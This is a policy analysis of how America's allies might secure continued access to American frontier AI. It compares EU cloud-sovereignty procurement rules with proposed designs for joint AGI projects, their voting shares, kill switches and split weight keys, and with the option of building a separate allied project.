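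In August, the academics Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski made the clearest call for a guarantee. They recommended that Britain negotiate access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, and that it run advanced models locally, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They also noticed a weakness in the usual fallback of keeping a model with freely available weights in reserve. Many of the best such models are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If Washington asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply and much of their reserve.

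### The July cable on kill switches

On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with talking points against the idea that American technology contains a kill switch. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June order, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Rubio told diplomats to say that "pausing narrow uses" of a technology, or requiring 30 days of testing, was not a kill switch, and that the government had no "magic button".

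The cable is right if a kill switch means a device in a government office. In June, Anthropic had the technical ability to turn the models off, and Commerce had the power to make it do so. For a user in Stockholm, the government's need to act through Anthropic delayed the shutdown only by hours. The cable's examples also don't describe the June order, which stopped foreigners from using two models for any purpose and was unrelated to the voluntary testing scheme.

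Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that the United States has a real kill switch and is willing to use it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. To counter such arguments, the cable described American AI as the best available and building rivals from scratch as a waste of time and resources. A promise of notice, or of the same treatment as American users, would have addressed Salla's concern better, but Washington does not appear to have offered allies either.

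## What the European Union asks of cloud providers

The European Union has probably published the fullest account of what America's allies want from a foreign technology supplier. In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote a test for companies bidding on one of its own cloud contracts. In June 2026 it proposed a law that would set conditions for the cloud services that public bodies buy throughout the EU. The law would cover AI systems that a supplier hosts and runs remotely, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), but neither text deals with joining an AGI project.

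### A minimum level and a weighted score

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives. Evaluators give each bid a level from 0 to 4 on every objective and reject it if any level is below the buyer's minimum. They also combine the bid's marks on the eight objectives into a score out of 100, which helps rank the remaining bids.

The Commission calls the levels Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels, or SEALs. At SEAL-0, companies outside the EU have exclusive control of the service under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, the law is enforceable, but the service still depends on foreign companies in important ways. At SEAL-3, those companies have only marginal control, and at SEAL-4, the service has no critical dependence on them.

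Evaluators consider both orders to disclose data and orders to cut off service. Under the legal objective, they assess the provider's exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act. Under the strategic objective, they assess whether the provider could keep the service secure if someone ordered it to stop providing the service or if its own supplier withdrew support.

To calculate the score, evaluators divide a bid's marks on each objective by the maximum, multiply the result by the objective's weight, and add up the eight figures. The table below shows this calculation for an imaginary American company that runs a service from European data centres with European support staff but has not legally separated the service from the rest of its business. The weights are the Commission's, while the marks and levels are made up.

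| Objective | Weight | Share of marks earned | Points | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: who owns, funds and directs the provider | 15% | 60% | 9 | SEAL-2 |
| Legal: which countries' laws reach it | 10% | 20% | 2 | SEAL-1 |
| Data and AI: who holds the keys, where processing happens, who trains the AI | 10% | 80% | 8 | SEAL-2 |
| Operational: who can run and repair the service | 15% | 80% | 12 | SEAL-2 |
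| Supply chain: where hardware and software come from | 20% | 65% | 13 | SEAL-2 |
| Technology: open standards and open-source software | 15% | 80% | 12 | SEAL-2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9 | SEAL-3 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 100% | 5 | SEAL-4 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **70** | **SEAL-1** |

The service scores 70, but if the buyer requires SEAL-2, evaluators must reject it because it falls below that level on law. A European rival with 55 points and SEAL-2 throughout stays in the competition. The score alone is a poor test of exposure to US orders, because a service with no marks on law could still reach 90. The Commission says it gave law a low weight because the procurement procedure already contained other legal safeguards. A government that copied the weights without the minimum level would lose most of the protection.

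The American company could probably fix its problem by moving the service into a separate European subsidiary. Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published in June 2026, separate entities and limited exposure to export controls are enough for SEAL-2 on law. Amazon's German companies might qualify. SEAL-3 requires complete insulation from non-EU law, which no subsidiary of an American company can promise. SEAL-4 also requires protection for international institutions against export controls, which would be relevant to the International Criminal Court.

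The guidance also acknowledges that SEAL-4 is not currently realistic, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. The Commission suggests relaxing SEAL-4, at least for a while.

### Who won the Commission's own contract

On 17 April 2026 the Commission awarded the contract, worth €180 million over six years, to four European bidders, according to Reuters' *EU Commission awards 180 million euro cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). The Commission had required bidders to reach at least SEAL-2. Three of the winners develop their own technology and reached SEAL-3: Luxembourg's Post Telecom with its French partners OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, Germany's STACKIT, and France's Scaleway.

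The fourth winner, a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, uses American software. The group includes S3NS, the joint venture between Thales and Google, and the French AI company Mistral. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) places the group at SEAL-2 and notes that only EU companies operate the Google technology. It is unclear whether any American company bid in its own name.

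S3NS was placed at the lower level, SEAL-2, even though it had already obtained SecNumCloud, the French qualification that certifies protection from non-European law. The Commission's guidance describes a SEAL-2 service as one that would keep running after a break with its technology supplier but would lose updates and security patches. That is a fair description of what would happen to S3NS if Google had to stop supplying it. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity.

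The Commission also claims in its announcement that SEAL-3 services are "immune from supply chain disruption from non-EU third parties". This is overstated, since the Commission acknowledges the dependence on foreign chips and defines SEAL-3 as leaving some foreign control. A broad American embargo on hardware would hurt all four winners, though much more slowly than an order to close accounts.

The evaluation also relied heavily on what bidders said about themselves. They answered 43 questions, 19 of them separately for each technical layer of the service, and the Commission found the answers laborious to assess. It later published a clarification after receiving questions about the method, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*.

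### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The framework was a test for one contract, but the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would apply to public bodies in every member state. By the Commission's figures, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission writes that the special versions cloud companies have launched in response to worries about sovereignty "do not address the core sovereignty issues" of foreign law and possible disruption.

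Nine days after the proposal came out, the US order took Anthropic's top models offline. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, by the law firm William Fry, argues that this made the EU's plans more prominent than any policy paper could have.

The bill would create four "Union assurance levels". These are a different scale from the SEALs, so a service at SEAL-2 would not automatically reach level 2. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria, which build on one another.

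| Level | Ownership | Foreign law | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign owner allowed, but the provider needs an establishment in the EU | Customer data stays in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise | No general guarantee |
| 2 | Foreign owner allowed, with safeguards | Safeguards must prevent foreign access to data and stop the owner making the provider apply foreign sanctions | Safeguards must prevent foreign disruption, and the provider needs a plan for replacing foreign software |
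| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country | Staff must be EU citizens; providers from recognised countries also need the level 2 safeguards | As at level 2, and outside support may come only from companies free of foreign control |
| 4 | No foreign control, without exceptions | Sensitive data stays in the EU without exceptions | No foreign control over how the software is designed and maintained |

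The ban on applying foreign sanctions exempts measures that are legitimate under EU or national law. A provider could therefore follow an American sanction on a Russian bank that the EU had also sanctioned, but probably not one on the International Criminal Court.

All four levels leave out hardware. This is a sensible concession, because otherwise almost no provider could reach level 4. But a service could then hold the highest rating and still be unable to replace its chips during a dispute with Washington.

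For levels 2 to 4, an independent auditor chosen by the provider checks the service every year. The authority in the country where the provider has its main European establishment then decides whether to recognise the level. Other countries' authorities can object, and the Commission settles disputes. American companies often base their European businesses in Ireland or Luxembourg, so those two countries might decide many of their applications.

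The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments vote, must both approve the bill. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) described it as still a proposal on 3 August. It was still one on 23 November, when Rubio's cable defending the CLOUD Act named it among the measures that shut out American suppliers, The News International reported. It is unclear how far either institution has got with its amendments. The rules would apply one year after the law enters into force.

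### Which public services would need which level

Every public body would have to use at least level 1. Each member state would assess which public activities matter for public order, in areas such as energy, health, policing, justice and defence, and assign them to level 2, 3 or 4. The state would consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign government read it or interrupted the service. The Commission would set the method and could override a country that chose too low a level. A public body that had to change cloud would have at most 12 months to do so.

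Most services would stay at the lower levels. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, cites a Commission estimate that about 10% of public-sector uses would need the highest levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1%.

The bill would also let a public body buy an unrecognised service in justified cases, such as when no adequate alternative existed, when a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or when compliance would cost disproportionately more. If the best American AI model were far ahead of its rivals, a ministry could argue that it had no adequate alternative, which would weaken the rules' protection where the ministry depended most on the United States.

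### Can an American provider reach the upper levels?

American providers cannot reach level 4, where the ban on foreign control has no exceptions. They probably cannot reach level 3 either, but that depends on a decision by the Commission, so press claims that no American provider could reach the upper levels may prove too broad.

To be recognised for level 3, a country would have to meet six conditions:

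1. The Commission has found that its privacy protection is adequate.
2. It cannot use its control over providers to get non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.
3. It cannot make providers disrupt a service or apply sanctions that European law does not accept.
4. It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
5. It keeps its market open to European cloud services.
6. It gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

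The United States partly meets the first condition, since the EU has approved transfers of personal data to American companies that join a certification scheme. It would struggle to meet the next three. The CLOUD Act makes providers disclose data, the 1977 sanctions law lets the president forbid them to serve a customer, and in June the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using two state-of-the-art models.

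Read literally, the third and fourth conditions would exclude many other friendly countries too. Britain and Japan, for example, have laws that let them impose sanctions and control exports. The Commission would presumably have to read the conditions more loosely to recognise any country, which would make recognition partly a political decision.

Level 2 is formally open to American companies, but two of its criteria are hard for them to meet. The provider must show that its safeguards prevent foreign access to customer data. Amazon's Nitro barrier might satisfy an auditor for virtual servers, but it would be less convincing for services whose operators can read some of the data. The provider must also show that its owner cannot make it obey foreign sanctions. The American order against the International Criminal Court binds foreign subsidiaries directly, and the shareholder of a German limited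 company can dismiss managers who refuse an instruction. A strict auditor might therefore fail every subsidiary of an American company, while a lenient one might accept separate staff and a promise to go to court.

William Fry's lawyers conclude that the level a provider can realistically reach depends more on its corporate structure and home country than on its engineering. This seems right for companies that sell American software themselves, but a European company that runs American software has better prospects. S3NS could plausibly reach level 3 if auditors did not regard its dependence on Google's licence as a form of control. They would have to consider this, because the annexes instruct them to look at commercial and financial links as well as shares and board seats. Level 4 would be out of reach because Google decides how the software develops.

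European cloud companies worry that the rules are too easy to get around. Their trade body, CISPE, argues in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* that a European intermediary could resell a foreign-controlled service at level 2, 3 or 4. The text of the rules supports this concern, because the ownership rules at levels 3 and 4 cover only subcontractors that deal directly with the provider and may need access to classified or sensitive information. An American company that supplied servers for encrypted data might fall outside them.

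### The objections

The American government had begun its campaign before the Commission published the bill. In his earlier cable, dated 18 February 2026, Rubio argued that foreign laws limiting data transfers disrupt the flow of data and raise costs and cybersecurity risks, according to *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (Satter and Alper, 2026). According to heise online's *US Government Intensifies Fight Against Data Sovereignty Initiatives*, he also warned that these laws limit AI and cloud services and give governments more power over citizens, which could lead to censorship. He told diplomats to promote other arrangements for moving data across borders.

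The censorship argument is weak against this bill, which mainly governs what public bodies buy, not what citizens may read or publish. It applies better to countries that force all companies to store data locally, where the police can reach it.

Cost is a more serious objection. The Commission accepts that public authorities and cloud companies would have to pay to comply, but expects faster procurement and cheaper systems to offset this. Those savings are speculative, while the costs of audits and of moving to another cloud are fairly certain. The exception for disproportionate cost would protect some buyers. ICLE also expects the pressure to spread to private companies. The Commission agrees that this is likely, writing in the preamble that regulated industries tend to copy public buyers. The bill would also let the Commission require risk measures from private companies in critical sectors.

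On quality, the Commission cites its own contract, in which it found that all four winners offered a high technical standard and that European providers were closing the gap. This is reasonable evidence for rented servers and the developer tools used on them, but much weaker evidence for AI, because Europe has no model as capable as the best American ones.

The cable's point about cybersecurity has some merit. Attackers work across borders, and a supplier that can compare activity in many countries may notice an attack sooner. Even at level 1, the bill would keep the software's telemetry inside the EU unless a public body explicitly allowed sharing. A ministry could therefore still let its supplier's global security team see the data.

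The problem is harder at level 4, where data that a risk assessment has found sensitive may never leave the EU. The Commission wants the highest level for the most critical uses, including defence, and European armed forces share a lot of information with the United States through NATO. The preamble preserves duties under EU law to cooperate across borders, but NATO's arrangements are not EU law. A defence ministry might need separate systems for national and allied work, which would cost more and slow joint operations.

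The trade dispute is over the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, in which the EU promised to let foreign companies compete for many public contracts. The agreement allows restrictions necessary to protect public order or safety. The Commission relies on this exception and argues that its risk assessments keep the restrictions proportionate. That argument is good for a police database but weaker for a town's website, although level 1 would still let American companies compete for the website. Washington could retaliate without waiting for a trade ruling.

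European governments have disagreed about excluding American suppliers. In 2022 France supported ownership rules in a planned EU security certificate for clouds, while Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and others resisted them. The certificate still does not exist. The bill would move the dispute from the certificate to procurement law, and Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the four levels as the bill's most contested element.

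ICLE makes the more basic objection that, at the highest levels, the bill requires providers to show that foreign governments and foreign supply chains cannot affect their services, which no provider of major cloud or AI services can credibly promise. This overstates the bill's requirements, which exclude hardware, but it is a fair warning against treating a level 4 certificate as proof that a service would survive an embargo.

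### What the rules add to American offers

The bill would require more than American companies now promise in their own clouds. Microsoft offers to contest a shutdown order in court, but level 2 would require safeguards that prevent such an order from disrupting service. AWS wrote the criteria that its auditor checks. The bill would instead set a single set of criteria for all providers and let customers claim compensation from a provider that broke the rules.

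The rules on data are also stricter. A provider could process data outside the EU only if the public body explicitly required it, so Microsoft could hardly rely on a default setting like the one that sends some Copilot requests abroad at busy times. From level 2 up, a provider could not use customers' data to train AI systems that foreign companies operate. It would also have to arrange source-code audits for important foreign software, block remote features that could disrupt the service, and keep a written plan for replacing the software if a foreign government restricted it.

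### What a partner in an AI project would still lack

A buyer learns much less from a source-code audit of an AI model than from one of ordinary software. Most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can read them line by line to find out what the model will refuse or whether someone has trained it to favour American interests. The bill does not give buyers a say in a model's training or a right to test the model before each update.

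It also does not entitle European governments to the newest models. The closest provision is the condition that a country must not impede the supply of advanced technology, but this only determines whether that country's companies may apply for level 3. If Washington held back a model, the Commission could withdraw the recognition, which would punish American cloud companies without giving Europe the model.

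The October framework is even less suitable as terms for joining an American project. To reach SEAL-3 on data and AI, a service needs AI designed in the EU. An American AGI system would fail that test even if a European company held the weights and ran them in Europe. The ally would have to drop the requirement, or accept the system at SEAL-2 and negotiate its own protection against a cut-off.

The Commission also wants Europe to build an alternative. Under the bill, projects to develop advanced AI could get computing time from the EU if at least three member states pooled their own resources. The EU would match what those countries contributed to the extent that its supercomputers had room, but the bill does not guarantee a fixed amount of computing power. A successful project would give European governments a fallback when bargaining with Washington.

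## Proposals for allied shares in an American AGI project

The EU's proposed rules would protect a ministry as a customer of a cloud company. Proposed designs for joint AGI projects would make allies members, with votes, a share of the profits and sometimes the means to shut the project down. No government is known to have adopted any of these designs, but they are the closest thing in print to terms for an ally. They differ a good deal in whether the ally could count on using the finished system.

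### MacAskill's draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill published one of the most concrete designs in January 2026 through the research group Forethought. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Nine countries would found the project. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, to improve the chances that China would join later. France is not a founder either, but it could buy in as an ordinary member.

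The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise attempt. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, which mainly means having agreed not to train frontier models of their own. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

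Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. For a project of that size, the eight smaller founders would pay an average of about $19 billion each for slightly under 2% of the equity. A country would need to contribute more than 1% of the investment to get a seat on the board, so New Zealand might not get one.

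MacAskill adds three protections against an American takeover of the project once AGI exists:

- Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
- The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to them.
- The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take the agreement of six of the nine.

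Cryptographers can split a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it, while any five learn nothing about it from their parts. This protects a stored copy of the weights well. But the weights, like a ministry's files, normally have to be decrypted before use, and whoever controls the machines might copy them then. MacAskill proposes the arrangement only "if technically feasible".

MacAskill's appendix contains a plain-English draft treaty that keeps the even split of computing power but omits the kill switches, the divided weights and any requirement that six founders agree. The omissions may be oversights, since he presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same plan. An ally would still have to get them corrected, because its rights would come from the treaty.

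The treaty would also bar members from training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations unless the project approved. MacAskill wants this ban because a monopoly would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking them. An ally would lose the right to build its own advanced model as a backup.

### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's essay also requires the consent of six founders for these, but his treaty does not. Major decisions under the treaty include the model's aims, its deployment, the release of its weights, the choice of AI company, amendments and enforcement.

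The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together would have only 48%. On this count the allies also have real influence, because the United States would need another 14.7 points to pass one. The eight other founders' 15 points would be just enough, bringing the total to 67%. If one founder of average size voted no, the total would fall to about 65% and the proposal would fail unless other members supported it.

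Companies that bought equity would get no votes. The treaty makes votes proportional to equity but doesn't specify whether the companies' shares count toward the total, which affects each voting shareholder's percentage of the vote.

| Equity included in the count | Points | US share of votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
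| Only the nine founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The second row would apply if companies bought all 23 points and their shares carried no votes. It could also apply on the first day, before the project had sold any of those points. The third row would apply if the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either. This is plausible because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without joining. Companies would then need to hold only 12 points for the United States to reach two-thirds.

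Under the treaty as drafted, the United States could choose the company, deploy the model and even amend the treaty by itself, whereas the rule in MacAskill's essay would require it to persuade five other founders. An ally could fix this with two short clauses, one restoring the six-founder rule and one counting shares in the total even when their holders do not vote.

The list of major decisions also omits some that matter to allies. It includes deploying a model, but not withdrawing one, suspending a single member's access, or approving a member's own training run. These therefore look like ordinary decisions, which the United States would control. An ally could argue that a suspension counts as enforcement and so needs a two-thirds majority, but the same rule would let the United States use its 52% to block enforcement against itself.

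### Intelsat and the Symphonie satellites

MacAskill bases his plan on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a worldwide satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also included long domestic calls, which helped the United States because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

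This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. European governments could therefore delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

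The United States got a quick agreement and control over the early choices by accepting that its position would weaken later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40% and began to transfer management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

Allies probably could not repeat this with AGI. In the 1960s, both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power in the second negotiation. MacAskill's treaty postpones permanent terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the American lead might have grown, and the United States might no longer need Dutch chipmaking machines or British researchers. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have less reason to make the same trade if it expected its dominance to increase.

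Votes in Intelsat also did not entitle Europeans to launches on American rockets. France and Germany developed two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie, and planned to launch them on a European rocket, Europa II. After Europa II failed on its only flight, in 1971, the two governments turned to NASA. The United States agreed to launch the satellites on the condition that France and Germany not use them commercially, which protected Intelsat from a competitor. NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975. French officials long cited those terms as a reason for Europe to have its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

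An ally in an AGI project could face the same problem. It might win a vote on how the project trains its model but still need American chips for its own AI system, and Washington could attach conditions to their sale.

### Bostrom's company and Belfield's partnership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, without a treaty at the start. In his American version, any one foreign country could hold perhaps 20%. He argues that established property law would protect investors better than rules created specially for the project. He also thinks that wealthy and powerful shareholders would resist any attempt to seize the company.

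The shares might give an ally less influence than it would expect from their price. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company had issued 99 one-vote shares and one 1,000-vote share, an ally with 20 of the one-vote shares would own a fifth of the company but have under 2% of the votes, while the holder of the 1,000-vote share would have 91%. An ally would therefore need to know which class it was being offered. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that he would like votes to be widely spread.

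Allied governments could also regulate the company's products at home. If its charter committed it to a public benefit, they could sue in American courts when it neglected that purpose. As a last resort they could seize its data centres on their territory. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Even if allied investors held shares in an American AGI project, the US government would keep the power to restrict sales of AI abroad, as Bostrom accepts. A German pension fund could therefore profit from a system that German ministries were forbidden to use. The June 2026 order against Anthropic similarly barred foreign users from the company's top models without taking anything from its foreign investors.

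In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost of an American-led project. This would give allies less say and possibly better access. The training clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield expects the US government to notify or consult its allies and then decide for itself, because it would not risk being outvoted. The allies' influence would come mainly from the threat to leave and take their money, researchers and chipmaking equipment with them.

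The project could run the model centrally and answer requests from member countries over the internet, or send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Monitors would check that the licence holders did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model. The project could also sell the licence holders its older chips once it had bought new ones.

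Forethought's draft treaty gives members only the right to buy remote access to models that the project has decided to make available. It sets no deadline for making them available and does not entitle anyone to a local copy. An ally with no vote in Belfield's partnership might therefore have better access to models than a founding member of MacAskill's.

The F-35 programme also shows what can happen to a junior partner. Turkey joined in 2002 and paid about $1.4 billion, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Washington had a serious reason, since it feared that the Russian radar would reveal the fighter's weaknesses. Even so, Turkey's payments gave it no right to delivery, and it never received its aircraft.

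### The power to stop a project and the right to be supplied

An ally can compare the three plans with the three cloud guarantees, although none of the plans was written as a cloud contract. On data residency, MacAskill would put half of the machines outside the United States but does not promise that requests from a Japanese ministry would stay in Japan. The project could process them in Virginia whenever the Japanese machines were busy, as Microsoft does with some Copilot requests. Bostrom would spread data centres across several countries, mainly to make the company harder to seize. Only Belfield's licensed copies would let an ally keep both its records and the processing at home.

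Licensed copies of the model also come closest to giving allies local control. A Dutch licence holder could run the model much as S3NS runs Google's cloud software in France, though it would have less freedom to change what it runs. Under MacAskill's and Bostrom's plans, an ally might host machines, vote and regulate without its own people operating anything.

The plans are weakest on continuity of service. If the United States cut off the Netherlands' access during a dispute, a Dutch prime minister with one of MacAskill's kill switches could stop the data centres, but Dutch hospitals would still have no service, and American and Japanese hospitals would lose theirs too. The switch is therefore useful mostly as a threat. It might deter Washington from seizing the whole project, because the allies would then have little left to lose by using it. The threat would be much less convincing over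 a delayed update or sanctions on one Dutch official, because everyone would know that the Netherlands did not want to do that much damage.

The United States is also a founder, so its leaders would have access to the same switches. Read literally, MacAskill's plan would let the US government stop the machines in Amsterdam, and European customers pay for sovereign clouds to avoid that risk.

Bostrom describes a version that no single country could trigger. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would keep running if five countries stopped sending messages, but would shut down if a sixth did. The United States could not get around this by blocking the messages, because the data centres would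 stop without them. It might eventually replace the chips or software that checked for the messages. Bostrom's version is probably easier for Washington to accept, but it gives no protection to an ally acting alone.

A share of an encryption key has similar limits. The Netherlands could refuse to help unlock a new model, but the other eight founders could still unlock it. Four founders would have to refuse together to keep it locked, and they would also be denying the model to themselves.

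The keys might keep allies supplied in one case. Under MacAskill's plan, unlocking the weights takes six founders, who need not include the United States. Six allies could then, in principle, unlock a model against Washington's wishes and run it on the half of the machines outside the United States. This would work only if they all held copies of what they needed and the American kill switch could not reach those machines. American negotiators would presumably notice this and ask for a veto.

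The power to stop is still valuable for other purposes. An ally might accept losing the service if it thought the model was escaping human control, or saw the US government using it to overturn an election. But the ally would have to negotiate separately for supply. Belfield's licensed copy would help, though US export controls would probably still apply to it, as to any other copy of American weights.

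### Building a separate project

Some writers conclude that an ally can be sure of supply only if it owns a frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June shutdown, Leicht (2026) estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to develop one. Of this, $275–300 billion would pay for computing, in the form of roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost $65 billion, because the project would have to match the pay of American laboratories without offering shares that might rise sharply in value. Another $80 billion, which Leicht calls "effectively a package of bribes", would go towards keeping the support of voters and local industries.

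Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, since he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join against American wishes. The coalition would still depend on American chips, and to keep getting them it would threaten to withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies that Nvidia's manufacturers need. This would be risky, because the coalition would be using up its best bargaining tool to protect a project that might fail.

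He offers the plan either as a blueprint or as proof that the idea is absurd, and he expects that none of it will happen. He also rejects the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the Americans. He argues that a second-best model will not help if Washington withholds the best ones, and that allies can buy American models if it doesn't.

This is persuasive about military advantage but too strict about continuity. A hospital that loses its American model needs a working replacement the next morning, but a model from the previous year might be enough. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes this more modest view. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea keep enough capacity and choice to bargain with, and concentrate on AI for factories, power grids and hospitals, where buyers care who controls the system. Even that would probably cost several hundred billion dollars,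 and it would leave some dependence on American suppliers. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

Planning a rival project could help allies even if they never built it. MacAskill and Belfield both list the threat of one among the ways allies could persuade Washington to include them. Belfield questions how credible the threat would be, because Japan and South Korea rely on American defence. Allies would also find it hard to repeat the threat after joining, because MacAskill's treaty would have them give up independent frontier training when they joined.

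Washington may object before any project begins. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Under the draft, countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Its immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint European and Japanese effort. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

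### What Washington has offered so far

The Genesis Mission, the US programme of AI for science, gives allies a much smaller role than any of these proposals would. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, found that all 24 organisations that signed collaboration agreements in December 2025 were American. The executive order that set up the programme details how American companies can get access to federal supercomputers, but it has only one sentence on foreign partners, about exploring cooperation "to the extent appropriate".

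Sofi proposes giving Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, the same kind of research agreements that companies get. If Australia trained a model on sonar recordings from its submarines, the model would stay under Australian control, and technical safeguards would prevent the United States from opening it alone. These terms resemble a sovereign cloud's protections against disclosure. They would not guarantee Australia time on the supercomputers, because Sofi also expects the agreements to contain termination clauses.

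Japan has joined Genesis since he wrote, so the programme is no longer closed to allies. But nothing announced so far gives Japan votes over the wider programme or a right to continued access in return for its money. President Trump was cautious about a newer scheme, an AI "accelerator" with Australia, India and Japan. In November he said the United States would join only "on a limited basis" and added, "We're keeping it in this country" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

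At the same press conference, on 20 November, Trump threatened American companies that build data centres abroad with "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take the data centres, and said he would not allow one planned in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not name the company. Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finland.

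The threat may never take effect. According to Stan, Trump said he had not yet told his officials, and none of the White House releases that day set out a policy. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) points out that Congress has the power to tax, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it to act. His party had just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He might be able to discourage foreign data centres without a tax, for instance by having the Commerce Department restrict exports of the chips they need.

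If he did follow through, the effect on allies would be considerable. MacAskill's treaty requires half of the project's computing power to be outside the United States, and Belfield's licence holders would need machines in their own countries. American sovereign clouds would also be harmed, because Amazon and Microsoft need data centres in Europe to keep European data there. A tax on new sites would leave existing ones running but make American companies less willing to add the AI chips that European customers already lack.
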